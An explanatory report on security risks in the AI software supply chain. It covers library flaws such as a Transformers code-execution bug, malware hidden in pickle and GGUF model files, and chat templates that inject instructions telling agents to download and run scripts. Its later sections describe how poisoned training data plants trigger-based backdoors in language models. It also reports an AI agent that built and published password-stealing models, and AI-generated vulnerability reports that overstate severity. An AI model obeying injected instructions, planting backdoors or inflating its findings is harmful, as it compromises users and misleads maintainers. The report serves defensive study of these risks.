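Criminals who steal passwords from thousands of companies at once are easier to notice than an intelligence service with a single target. A spy can write code that activates only on that target's servers, or add what looks like an ordinary programming mistake and exploit it in secret. Someone who later found the mistake would probably fix it and report it as accidental, since code alone seldom reveals what its author intended. Governments may classify the operations they uncover, and a maintainer under pressure from a security service has good reason to stay silent.

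The small number of known state insiders is therefore weak evidence that they are rare. Supporters of exclusion can reasonably still worry about easyjson and fast-glob, even though nobody found harmful code in either. But a state that wants to tamper with a library can also invent a contributor or steal an account, and a nationality rule stops neither. A real maintainer is useful to a hostile government mainly because a long, honest record makes other developers less suspicious. The danger is greatest where one person in that government's country controls a widely used package. Requiring a second maintainer outside the country to approve each release would reduce the danger without forcing everyone to replace the package.

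## Accidental flaws in libraries and the people who fix them

Most security flaws in libraries are honest mistakes, such as a missing check on an untrusted file. People who prioritize maintenance believe that these mistakes, and the shortage of people to repair them, endanger users more than sabotage does. Accidental flaws certainly outnumber known attacks and affect far more installations. It is much harder to tell whether they do more harm, because attackers never exploit most of them.

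### How a fix reaches users

Someone who finds a flaw in an open-source library normally tells the maintainers privately, so that attackers do not learn of it first. Many finders set a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish the details even if no fix exists. The maintainers reproduce the problem, write a fix, test it and release a new version. They or the finder also publish an advisory, usually with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue that security scanners use.

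The new version can then take a while to reach users. The Dublin insurer's chatbot runs on vLLM, which needs Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models. If Transformers has a flaw, the insurer must wait for Hugging Face to fix it. If the insurer's version of vLLM doesn't accept the fixed release, the insurer must also wait for vLLM's maintainers. Loose version requirements shorten the wait, but they also let in malicious releases, as happened with LiteLLM.

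Once maintainers add a fix to the public code, attackers can read it and see where the flaw was, so users who have not updated may be in more danger than before.

### How far one flaw can reach

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mapped the libraries used with language models in *Understanding Large Language Model Supply Chain*. They searched PyPI and npm for terms such as "LLM", "GPT" and "chatbot" and collected 44,303 packages. They used a language model to read each package's description, then reviewed the doubtful cases by hand, which left 15,725 relevant packages. In a random check of 238 packages, about 95% were correctly classified.

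About 63% of these packages have no link to any other package on the map. Many of the rest depend on a few hubs. OpenAI's library for calling its models has 1,891 direct dependents, the data library pandas has 1,864 and Transformers has 1,043.

The researchers then traced 180 known flaws through the map. A Transformers flaw from 2023 could reach 1,336 downstream packages, or about 8% of the total. Most flaws reach far fewer. Two steps downstream, a flaw affected 142 packages on average, but the median was five.

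A package is at risk only if it calls the flawed part of a library. The map cannot show which packages do, so these figures are closer to upper limits for the packages counted. The map also leaves out the private software of companies such as the Dublin insurer.

### The Transformers flaw of June 2026

In June 2026 the company Pluto Security publicised a flaw in Transformers that let a downloaded model run an attacker's code on the user's computer. Transformers has a safety setting, on by default, that is supposed to prevent this, but the attack worked even with the setting on.

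Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* traces the flaw to the way Transformers loaded each model's configuration file, which lists settings such as vocabulary size. The library copied every setting without checking which ones an outsider should control. One internal setting determined which code ran part of the model's calculations, and Transformers could download that code from Hugging Face. An attacker could therefore name their own package in the file, and the library would download and run it. Hugging Face's developers had blocked the public form of this setting in downloaded files but had missed the internal one.

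The flaw appeared on 29 August 2025 in a release that tidied up how the library loads such code. Pluto reported it on 23 February 2026 to huntr, a service that pays people for finding flaws in AI software. An automated system wrongly closed the report as a duplicate of an unrelated one from 2024, so Pluto also alerted Hugging Face through GitHub. Hugging Face released the fix in version 5.3.0 on 4 March. The library now ignores the dangerous settings in downloaded files and asks for the user's consent before running code from outside an official collection. Pluto would have preferred a list of permitted settings, because a list of forbidden ones can miss a dangerous setting added later.

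Users had little reason to update quickly. The release notes mentioned "a security vulnerability" once, among routine changes, with no indication of its severity. The CVE entry came out on 24 May, 81 days after the fix. Weekly downloads of fixed versions did not exceed those of vulnerable ones until early April, and in late May about 23% of weekly downloads were still of vulnerable versions. Many people were using version 4, for which Pluto lists no fixed release. To get the fix, they had to move to version 5, and a change of major version often breaks existing programs.

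SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) cites Pluto's estimate that people downloaded vulnerable versions 232 million times in six months. Far fewer computers were at risk, because the attack also needed an optional package called kernels, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. But Pluto says this package is common on the graphics-card servers that hold the most valuable data. If the attack works, the attacker's code runs with all of the victim's permissions on the computer, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026).

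Other flaws in the same library took longer to fix. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys information about flaws and reports them to developers, submitted one to a bounty programme in November 2024. The flaw still had no available fix (making it a "zero-day") when the initiative published it thirteen months later in *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers Transformer-XL Model Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025). OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes another way around the safety setting, through a different part of Transformers, which remained open after an earlier route had been fixed.

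### What developers say about security

In *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025), Nguyen, Le and Babar of Adelaide University studied the security problems that developers discuss in public. The paper is separate from the Plexal and GCSCC study of the same name. The researchers started with Hugging Face models that had at least one download and one "like", followed links to the projects' GitHub pages, and collected about 2.2 million discussions from the two sites. They then trained a small language model on examples they had labelled by hand and used it to pick out 312,868 discussions that seemed to concern security.

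The researchers then analysed a sample of 753 posts and identified 32 kinds of problem and 24 kinds of solution. The table shows how often each theme came up, though a single post could mention several.

| Theme | Mentions of problems | Mentions of solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System and software | 945 | 369 |
| External tools and dependencies | 339 | 289 |
| Models | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

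The researchers do not report, in the table or elsewhere, what share of the problems had a known solution. Some of the solutions are only suggestions, and a software change sometimes addresses a problem with a model. But the themes differ greatly. Developers can usually upgrade or replace a faulty dependency, while for models and data they mostly rely on workarounds such as rewording a prompt.

The most common problem, in 35% of posts, was incompatibility, such as a file type that made a program crash. Many engineers would call that an ordinary bug. Among dependency problems, developers mentioned outdated packages with known flaws more often than malicious packages. This is only weak evidence that neglect is the greater concern, because an old version number is much easier to notice than a backdoor.

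### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

Flaws have become much easier to find. Language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). There were 93,450 new CVEs from all finders in 2026 up to 9 November, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by the security company VulnCheck. VulnCheck credits only about 0.5% of them to Anthropic, but Anthropic has yet to publish the details of many of its discoveries.

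The best public data on repairs come from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which has used Claude Mythos and other models to search open-source software for flaws since April 2026. One flaw it found, in an encryption library, would have let an attacker forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and so run a convincing copy of a bank's site. The library's maintainers have fixed it.

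The May figures below come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from Anthropic's later update of it (2026). The last row is calculated by subtraction.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws with a known fix | 97 | 629 |
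| Flaws with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share with a fix doubled, from 6% to 12%, while the backlog tripled. Many of the reports were recent, so maintainers had had little time to deal with them.

Anthropic's public ledger, which gives a status for each finding, marks only 217 of the 629 patched flaws as "fixed", according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Glasswing*. Critics often quote the lower number. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a VulnCheck analysis of the ledger that found 217 fixes and a further 4,866 flaws that maintainers had been told about. The 629 figure is the better measure of repairs, though most of the reported flaws remain open on either count.

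### The load on maintainers

Maintainers spend time on reports even when they are wrong. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 candidate flaws by November. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%, but Anthropic counts a flaw as confirmed even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer does not plan to fix it. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything.

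Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports. According to VulnCheck, his project published 34 of them, of which it rejected 19, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Since 26 October, curl has required reports of low and medium severity to be filed publicly because of the volume arriving from all sources. Overstated severity makes it harder to decide which reports to read first. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

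VulnCheck, which sells data about flaws and has an interest in the debate, doubts that Anthropic's discoveries are as dangerous as Anthropic suggested. It points out that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. But the number could also be low because maintainers fixed the worst flaws before attackers found them.

Checking reports before sending them seems to help. Cornelißen's own, much smaller AI-assisted project verified each flaw and attached a reproducible demonstration. It reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, and developers have fixed 80% of them. This approach moves work from the maintainer to the finder and limits how many flaws one team can report.

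AI has not so far removed the shortage of people to fix flaws. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing the program's behaviour, and few patches did. Some passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. The six flaws were unusually complex and both companies have since released stronger models, so results on ordinary flaws today may well be better, but a maintainer would still have to review each patch.

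Fixing a flaw before an attack clearly helps defenders, and AI has led to hundreds of such fixes. A report left unaddressed for months is much less useful, since attackers can search the same code with similar tools. Anthropic itself describes the human capacity to check reports and to write and deploy fixes as the bottleneck. More scanning will therefore do little for security unless maintainers get more help, either money or engineers from the companies that use their work.

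### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts most of the responsibility on companies that sell digital products. It became law on 10 December 2024 and takes effect in stages.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to tell the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. They must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. They must also report severe security incidents. These duties cover products already on sale.

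Most of the other rules apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to:

- check that third-party components, including free open-source ones, do not make the product insecure;
- report any flaw they find in a component to its maintainer, and share the fix if they write one;
- keep a bill of materials that lists at least the product's direct dependencies;
- provide free security updates, normally for at least five years.

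The act has lighter rules for an "open-source software steward", an organisation that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. The PyTorch Foundation, which hosts PyTorch and vLLM, would probably qualify. From December 2027 stewards must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited flaws in software they help to develop. Stewards cannot be fined for breaking these rules. Volunteers who only contribute code to other people's projects have no duties under the act.

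The duty to share fixes could help maintainers, because a company that repairs its own copy of a library can no longer keep the repair to itself. But the act does not require companies to pay maintainers or write fixes for others, and some companies may just send volunteers more questionnaires. The minimum bill of materials covers only direct dependencies, which make up about 40% of all packages in Cesarano and Monperrus's collection of 48 AI projects.

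Many chatbots will fall outside the act. It covers products placed on the EU market, so it probably doesn't apply to a chatbot that is only part of the Dublin insurer's website, but it probably does apply to one built into the insurer's phone app.

### Comparing neglect with malice

The Transformers flaw and the March attack on LiteLLM show why the totals are hard to compare. People downloaded vulnerable versions of Transformers about 2,000 times as often as the malicious LiteLLM releases. But Pluto names no victim of the Transformers flaw, while the LiteLLM releases were built to steal passwords from every computer that ran them.

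Accidental flaws can also do enormous damage. In December 2021, criminals and state hackers around the world exploited Log4Shell, a mistake in Log4j, a Java library maintained largely by volunteers. One such case can outweigh thousands of flaws that nobody exploits, so the average damage from past flaws is a poor predictor of the damage from the next one.

Neglect and malice also overlap. The XZ Utils attackers exploited an overworked maintainer, and the LiteLLM attackers used credentials that companies had failed to replace. OpenAI's agents escaped their test through an accidental flaw in a package server. Better maintenance would have made all three incidents harder to carry out, so classifying each as either neglect or malice understates the value of maintenance.

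Excluding components by country of origin does little to protect against accidental flaws, because a hostile government can exploit a mistake in any country's software. It may also learn of the mistake early. An engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found the Log4Shell flaw and reported it to the library's maintainers. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with the company for not telling the ministry promptly. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use.

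Users can still weigh the two dangers when deciding how quickly to update. Vulnerable versions of Transformers still had millions of downloads a week nearly three months after the fix, so PyPI's recommended cooldown of a few days would add little to the usual delay. But a fix for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting should be installed at once.

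## Whether a downloaded model file is safe to open

Several common ways of sharing models let the publisher include code that runs on the user's computer, so attackers seldom need a mistake like the Transformers flaw. The code they include is ordinary malware, unlike behaviour hidden in the weights, and engineers can block most of it without understanding how the model works.

### How a model file can run code

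A saved model is mostly a long list of numbers, but the program that opens it also needs information about how to assemble them into a model. *Pickle*, Python's own format for saving objects, stores this information as a series of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the object when the file is opened. Some of these instructions import a function and call it, and the format puts almost no limit on which function, so it could be one that runs system commands. Someone who publishes a model in this format can therefore run code on the computer of anyone who opens the file.

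Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *PickleBall* that security researchers have publicised the problem with the pickle format since 2011. Pickle stayed popular because it can store nearly any Python object and because PyTorch uses it. The team found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle files in March 2025. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 came only as pickle files.

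Another route is *custom code*. A repository can include Python files that define how its model works. Developers of a new kind of model need these files until libraries support the design. Transformers runs them only if the user turns on a setting called `trust_remote_code`. Anyone who turns it on is running a stranger's program, usually before the weights have loaded. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a critical risk on Hugging Face and on the Chinese hubs ModelScope and OpenCSG. The Transformers flaw could be exploited even with the setting off.

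People who run compressed models on their own computers often use *GGUF* files, which contain a small program called a *chat template*. The template turns the conversation into the single text that the model reads, marking who wrote each message. Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the usual programs for GGUF files run the template in a restricted environment, where it cannot reach the operating system. But the template still controls what the model reads, so it can add instructions that never appear in the chat window. If the model is an agent with permission to run commands, an added instruction may be enough to make it download and start malware.

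GGUF files can also contain extra data after the weights. Software that loads these files reads only the parts listed in the header, so an attacker can store a whole program there without changing how the model behaves.

### What safetensors removes

Hugging Face released a safer format, *safetensors*, in September 2022. A safetensors file holds the weights and a description of how to arrange them, but no code to run. The loader also rejects any file longer than the length given in its description, so nobody can attach a program to the end.

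The safetensors format protects only the weights file. The same repository can hold custom code and a chat template in separate files, and many repositories keep an older pickle copy of the model for compatibility. Derivative models can also reintroduce pickle. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1 with an extra pickle file of training settings, although the original developers had released all three in safetensors.

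For models that exist only as pickle files, PyTorch has a restricted loader that permits a short list of harmless functions and rejects anything else. It has been the default since version 2.6.

### Nearly 17,000 flagged models

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied how far models with a security warning spread into other people's software. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. They searched for each model's exact name on GitHub and in Spaces, the web applications Hugging Face hosts, and used Hugging Face's records of base models to find derivatives.

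Of the flagged models, 3,757 appeared in project code, across 5,040 repositories in total. Developers had fine-tuned 136 of them into 419 derivatives, and 1,239 Spaces used at least one.

The researchers then examined how programs load these models in 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test files. They turned each file into a graph that linked the model's name to the functions using it, and searched the graphs for recurring patterns. Some programs passed the name straight to a loading function, while others passed it through variables, helper functions or a condition. None of the recurring patterns included a check of who had published the model or whether the file had changed. The conditions tested practical matters, such as whether a copy was already on the disk.

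This is good evidence that developers rarely check models, but it does not mean that Hugging Face held 17,000 attacks. A flag mostly means that a file uses an unsafe format or operation, which many legitimate files do. The flagged model with the most references was a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. Flagged models also include YOLO11, an image-recognition model published by its own developer, Ultralytics. The researchers looked up the warnings for 289 of the models in their code sample. Protect AI had flagged 237 of these for code that could run when someone opened the file, 59 for operations that could run during use (some were in both groups), and none for a backdoor.

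The researchers found 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way relevant to that model's weakness, and all but one lacked the matching safeguard. This probably overstates the danger, because the count includes code that calls PyTorch's loader without mentioning the restricted mode, which current versions of PyTorch turn on by default. The researchers did not run any of the programs, and they caution that a reference to a flagged model does not prove exploitation.

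Working attack code in a model file doesn't prove that a criminal uploaded it. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes an earlier search in which the security company JFrog flagged about 100 models on Hugging Face. Around a fifth of them opened a connection that could give an outsider control of the user's computer. JFrog noted that other security researchers might have uploaded some of the models.

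### Attacks found in 2026

Some attacks were real, and several relied on a famous name. In May 2026, a repository posing as OpenAI's Privacy Filter model appeared among the most popular on Hugging Face, with over 200,000 downloads, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). Its publisher had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a script that installed password-stealing malware on Windows computers.

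In October, Pluto Security reported 31 repositories from seven accounts that posed as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. The repositories relied on users to turn on custom code (Antipov, 2026, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*). The most popular had 28,412 downloads and contained no model, only a script that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's server. Hugging Face's scanners raised no alarm because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats and did not recognise what the Python code would do. Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted the first accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

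Pluto estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000. It suspects a Chinese-speaking criminal, partly because of comments in the code, but has not identified anyone. As with the fake DeepSeek packages of 2025, a ban on Chinese models would have helped only by chance, and it would not have stopped anyone from downloading the fake OpenAI model.

On 24 November, JFrog reported malicious models built by an AI agent. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how the agent, ARTEX, ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and published a fake Llama model that stole passwords and keys. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine during a test and posted the agent's OpenAI key and database password to Hugging Face. Five hours later, the same account published a second malicious model, which drew no warning.

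Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a victim. Nobody has publicly identified the person directing the agent. The first model combined pickle files, custom code and a chat template written to escape its restricted environment. Current versions of PyTorch and Transformers block all three by default, but some servers process chat templates without restrictions.

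Two days later, a security project called Malspark ran the widest search, scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. It found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. All five were GGUF files advertised as "uncensored" or altered to refuse fewer requests.

Two of the files came from an account called Mir2k. Each had a *trojan*, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, stored after the weights. Mir2k uploaded the files with harmless chat templates on 22 and 24 November, then replaced the templates on 26 November. The new templates made the model begin every answer with a command that would extract and start the trojan. The account had also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B.

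The other three came from an account called timdedid. If the user's message contained the words "What is", their template added a fake system instruction for an agent to download and run a script.

Opening any of the five files does nothing by itself, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026). A person has to paste the command into a terminal, or an agent has to obey the instruction and have permission to carry it out. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, as Düzgün acknowledges in his text, though his title calls them "victims". Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected, if any. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but a copy of one remained on Ollama, another distribution site, with 173 downloads, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026).

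Finding only five malicious repositories among 3.27 million is reassuring, but the count probably covers one technique better than the rest. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only 226,310 of the repositories contain GGUF files, so the rate among those is about one in 45,000. Hubs had already removed many of the malicious models found earlier in the year.

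### False alarms across the hub

Finding a few malicious models among millions is hard even with a very accurate scanner. Suppose a scanner catches every malicious model and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. If it checked the same 3,273,389 repositories, it would raise about 3,270 false alarms along with the five genuine ones. Only about one alarm in 650 would be genuine, and somebody would have to examine them all to find the malicious models.

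Existing tools make more mistakes than this. Kellas and colleagues tested four, including their own PickleBall, on 252 harmless and 84 malicious pickle models.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged or blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScan | Searches the file for functions known to be dangerous | 10.7% | 6.3% |
| ModelTracer | Opens the file and watches for suspicious actions | 47.6% | 0% |
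| PyTorch's restricted loader | Permits only a short list of functions | 0% | 37.7% |
| PickleBall | Permits the functions that the model's own library needs | 0% | 20.2% |

The two scanners miss attacks because nobody can list every dangerous function or action. The two loaders allow only what is on a list, so they stopped every attack in the test but also refused some harmless models. Their error rates would be lower on ordinary models, because the sample includes many from libraries that save unusual objects. In a separate check, PyTorch's restricted loader would have refused a model in 15.4% of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files.

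False alarms are a much smaller problem for a company than for a hub. At ModelScan's error rate, a company that checks 20 harmless models should expect about one false alarm, which an engineer can investigate. The company can also refuse all pickle files, so that nobody has to judge whether a particular one is malicious.

### Taking over a trusted name

Programs usually request a model by its publisher's account name and the model's name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) gives the invented example "DentalAI/toothfAIry". If DentalAI deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register that account name again and upload a different model called toothfAIry. Every program that still requests the old model will then receive the new one.

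Renaming or selling a model can lead to the same result with less warning. When a publisher moves a model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address, so existing programs keep working. If the publisher then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the redirection stops and programs download the stranger's model. After a plain deletion, the programs break first, so their developers have a chance to notice.

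Saraf and Balassiano, who work for the American security company Palo Alto Networks, found that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry offered models from Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. They registered abandoned account names and uploaded models containing code that connected back to their own computers. When they deployed these models through the two services, they gained access to the environments running them. Google's environment was an isolated container with limited reach.

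They also found thousands of open-source projects that requested models under names anyone could claim. Google has scanned for such models daily since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, and no longer lets customers deploy them. When the researchers published their findings that September, anyone who loaded a model by name alone was still vulnerable.

Pinning a model to an exact revision or keeping a private copy prevents this. Pinning works because the stranger's repository will not contain that revision, so the download should fail. But few projects pin their models.

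Pinning would also have helped against Mir2k, who changed the templates days after uploading the files. Someone who had pinned the first version would have kept a harmless template, though the file would still have contained the trojan. KIberblick similarly notes that recording a file's cryptographic fingerprint shows that the file has not changed, but not that it was originally safe.

### Closing the routes

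Users can close most of these routes with tools that already exist.

| Route | Safeguard | What it costs or leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pickle files | Use safetensors, or PyTorch's restricted loader | Some older models will not open |
| Custom code | Leave the setting off, or read the code first | Some new designs will not run yet |
| Chat templates | Replace the template with a reviewed one, and keep agents from running commands freely | Someone has to review the template |
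| Programs hidden after the weights | Use safetensors | Many compressed models exist only as GGUF files |
| Changed or hijacked repositories | Pin a revision or keep a private copy | Someone has to check each new version |

The Dublin insurer could accept only safetensors files, leave custom code disabled and take the chat template from Alibaba's own release instead of the Polish hobbyist's. It could also first load the model on a machine with no internet connection or stored passwords, which would limit the damage from flaws in the loading software, such as the one in Transformers.

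These measures work the same way for American, Chinese and European models. A buyer who takes them can largely rule out malware that runs when the model loads, and DeepSeek already publishes R1 in safetensors. This addresses part of the case for excluding DeepSeek's models, since the Department of Homeland Security gave possible malware as one reason to remove them.

### Why safer practices spread slowly

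Converting a model from pickle to safetensors is easy, but its owner has to agree. Hugging Face has a tool that does the conversion and sends the result to the owner as a proposed change. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) finds that 83.5% of these proposals remain unmerged. Some owners have presumably abandoned their repositories, and the rest have little to gain, since the benefit goes to whoever downloads the model.

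Compatibility problems also discourage safer loading. The language library flair saves objects that PyTorch's restricted loader does not permit, so flair's developers turned the loader off to keep their models working. A user who follows flair's instructions opens a pickle file without this protection and may never learn that it exists.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend that download tools warn developers who request a flagged model. So many flagged models are harmless that developers would probably soon learn to ignore the warnings. The researchers also suggest requiring an explicit decision before a program uses a risky setting. This seems more promising, because the developer would see the warning only when about to run a stranger's code.

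## Whether harmful behaviour trained into a model can be found

A model file that is safe to open can still have harmful behaviour trained into its weights. Testers cannot reliably find such behaviour, so buyers have reason to ask who made a model. Researchers can find simple backdoors in models of moderate size, mostly ones that they or their colleagues planted, but nobody can show that a large model has none.

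### How poisoned examples create a backdoor

Training adjusts a model's weights until its output resembles the examples in its dataset. An attacker who wants a backdoor adds examples in which a trigger, such as a rare phrase, comes just before the harmful output. The other examples teach ordinary behaviour. The model learns both because producing the harmful output after the trigger and behaving normally otherwise fits the whole dataset best.

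Attackers can make a model's harmful behaviour depend more precisely on a trigger by also training it on examples without the trigger. For instance, they could pair some harmful requests with refusals, and pair others that contain the trigger with full answers. The model then refuses harmful requests whenever the trigger is absent, so an ordinary safety test does not reveal the behaviour.

Many people along the supply chain could plant harmful behaviour in a model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists the original developer, later fine-tuners, people who merge or compress models, anyone who breaks into a distribution service, and outsiders who poison training data. For the Dublin insurer's chatbot, a stranger could have posted malicious text online, which Alibaba then collected to train Qwen, or slipped false conversations into the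 public dataset that the Brazilian developer used. Alibaba's staff or the Brazilian developer could have poisoned their own training runs. If Qwen already had a backdoor, the Brazilian developer and the Polish hobbyist could have passed it on without knowing.

The original developer has the most freedom to add harmful behaviour, because it controls the data, the training and the published test results. It doesn't need poisoned data to do this. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* describes how to plant a backdoor by changing a small number of weights after training.

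### Getting poison into public datasets

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two cheap ways for an attacker to get poisoned data into a dataset. Researchers had for years studied what such data would do without asking how an attacker would get it there.

Large image datasets such as LAION-400M list web addresses and captions instead of storing pictures, and whoever trains a model downloads the pictures from those addresses. When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and serve different pictures from the old addresses. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60 a year. Researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets, returned an error message instead of a picture, and logged the requests. In six months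 they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. The model mislabelled a chosen picture in 60% of trials. This was a planted error rather than a backdoor, but it shows how little of the training data an attacker needs to control.

The other method targets the copies of Wikipedia that language models train on. The site makes these copies twice a month, going through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can work out when an article will be copied and insert false text just before. Moderators usually correct the live page within minutes, but the false text stays in the copy.

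Carlini and colleagues searched two of the datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served altered pictures, and found no sign of a real attack. They recommended publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of every picture so that downloaders can reject any that have changed. Six of the ten datasets adopted such checks, but three datasets published after the paper first appeared did not.

Web comments give attackers a broader way to poison training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 sampled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of inserted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters of an open training dataset. Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt to comment on a random page would add the comment to the training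 data. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. The researchers posted nothing on real websites, whose spam filters might have stopped many of the comments.

### How many documents an attacker needs

The figure of 250 documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which reports an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. It found that an attack's success depended on the absolute number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

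Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The documents were meant to make the models write gibberish after a trigger. Each one contained up to 1,000 characters of normal text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. Larger models probably learn a pattern from fewer examples, and clean text does little to undo this learning because it almost never contains the trigger.

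The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in two further tests. In one, a trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. In the other, the team fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests when they came with a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach and does little harm. The researchers chose it because they could measure it without further training, and they did not test whether it would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The experiment also does not show that 250 documents would be enough to teach a subtler behaviour or to affect a model with a trillion parameters.

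### A backdoor that runs commands

A year later, a team that included some of the same researchers tested a more dangerous behaviour and trained the models into working agents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent download and run an attacker's script on its user's computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data in three more stages: fine-tuning on example conversations, training on preferences between safer and less safe answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

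The most effective poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing, such as change logs and forum answers, and stated as fact that the command belonged with the trigger. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user at that company would supply without the attacker's help. The other was a string of rare punctuation marks that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it.

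For each prompt the researchers let the agent try 32 times and counted a success if it produced the command at least once.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File path containing "anthropic" | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare punctuation | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Counting 32 attempts as one overstates the attack's reliability. A result of 92.7% implies an average success rate of at least about 8% per attempt, which is still serious for an agent that encounters the trigger every day. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they scored about the same as clean models on ordinary benchmarks.

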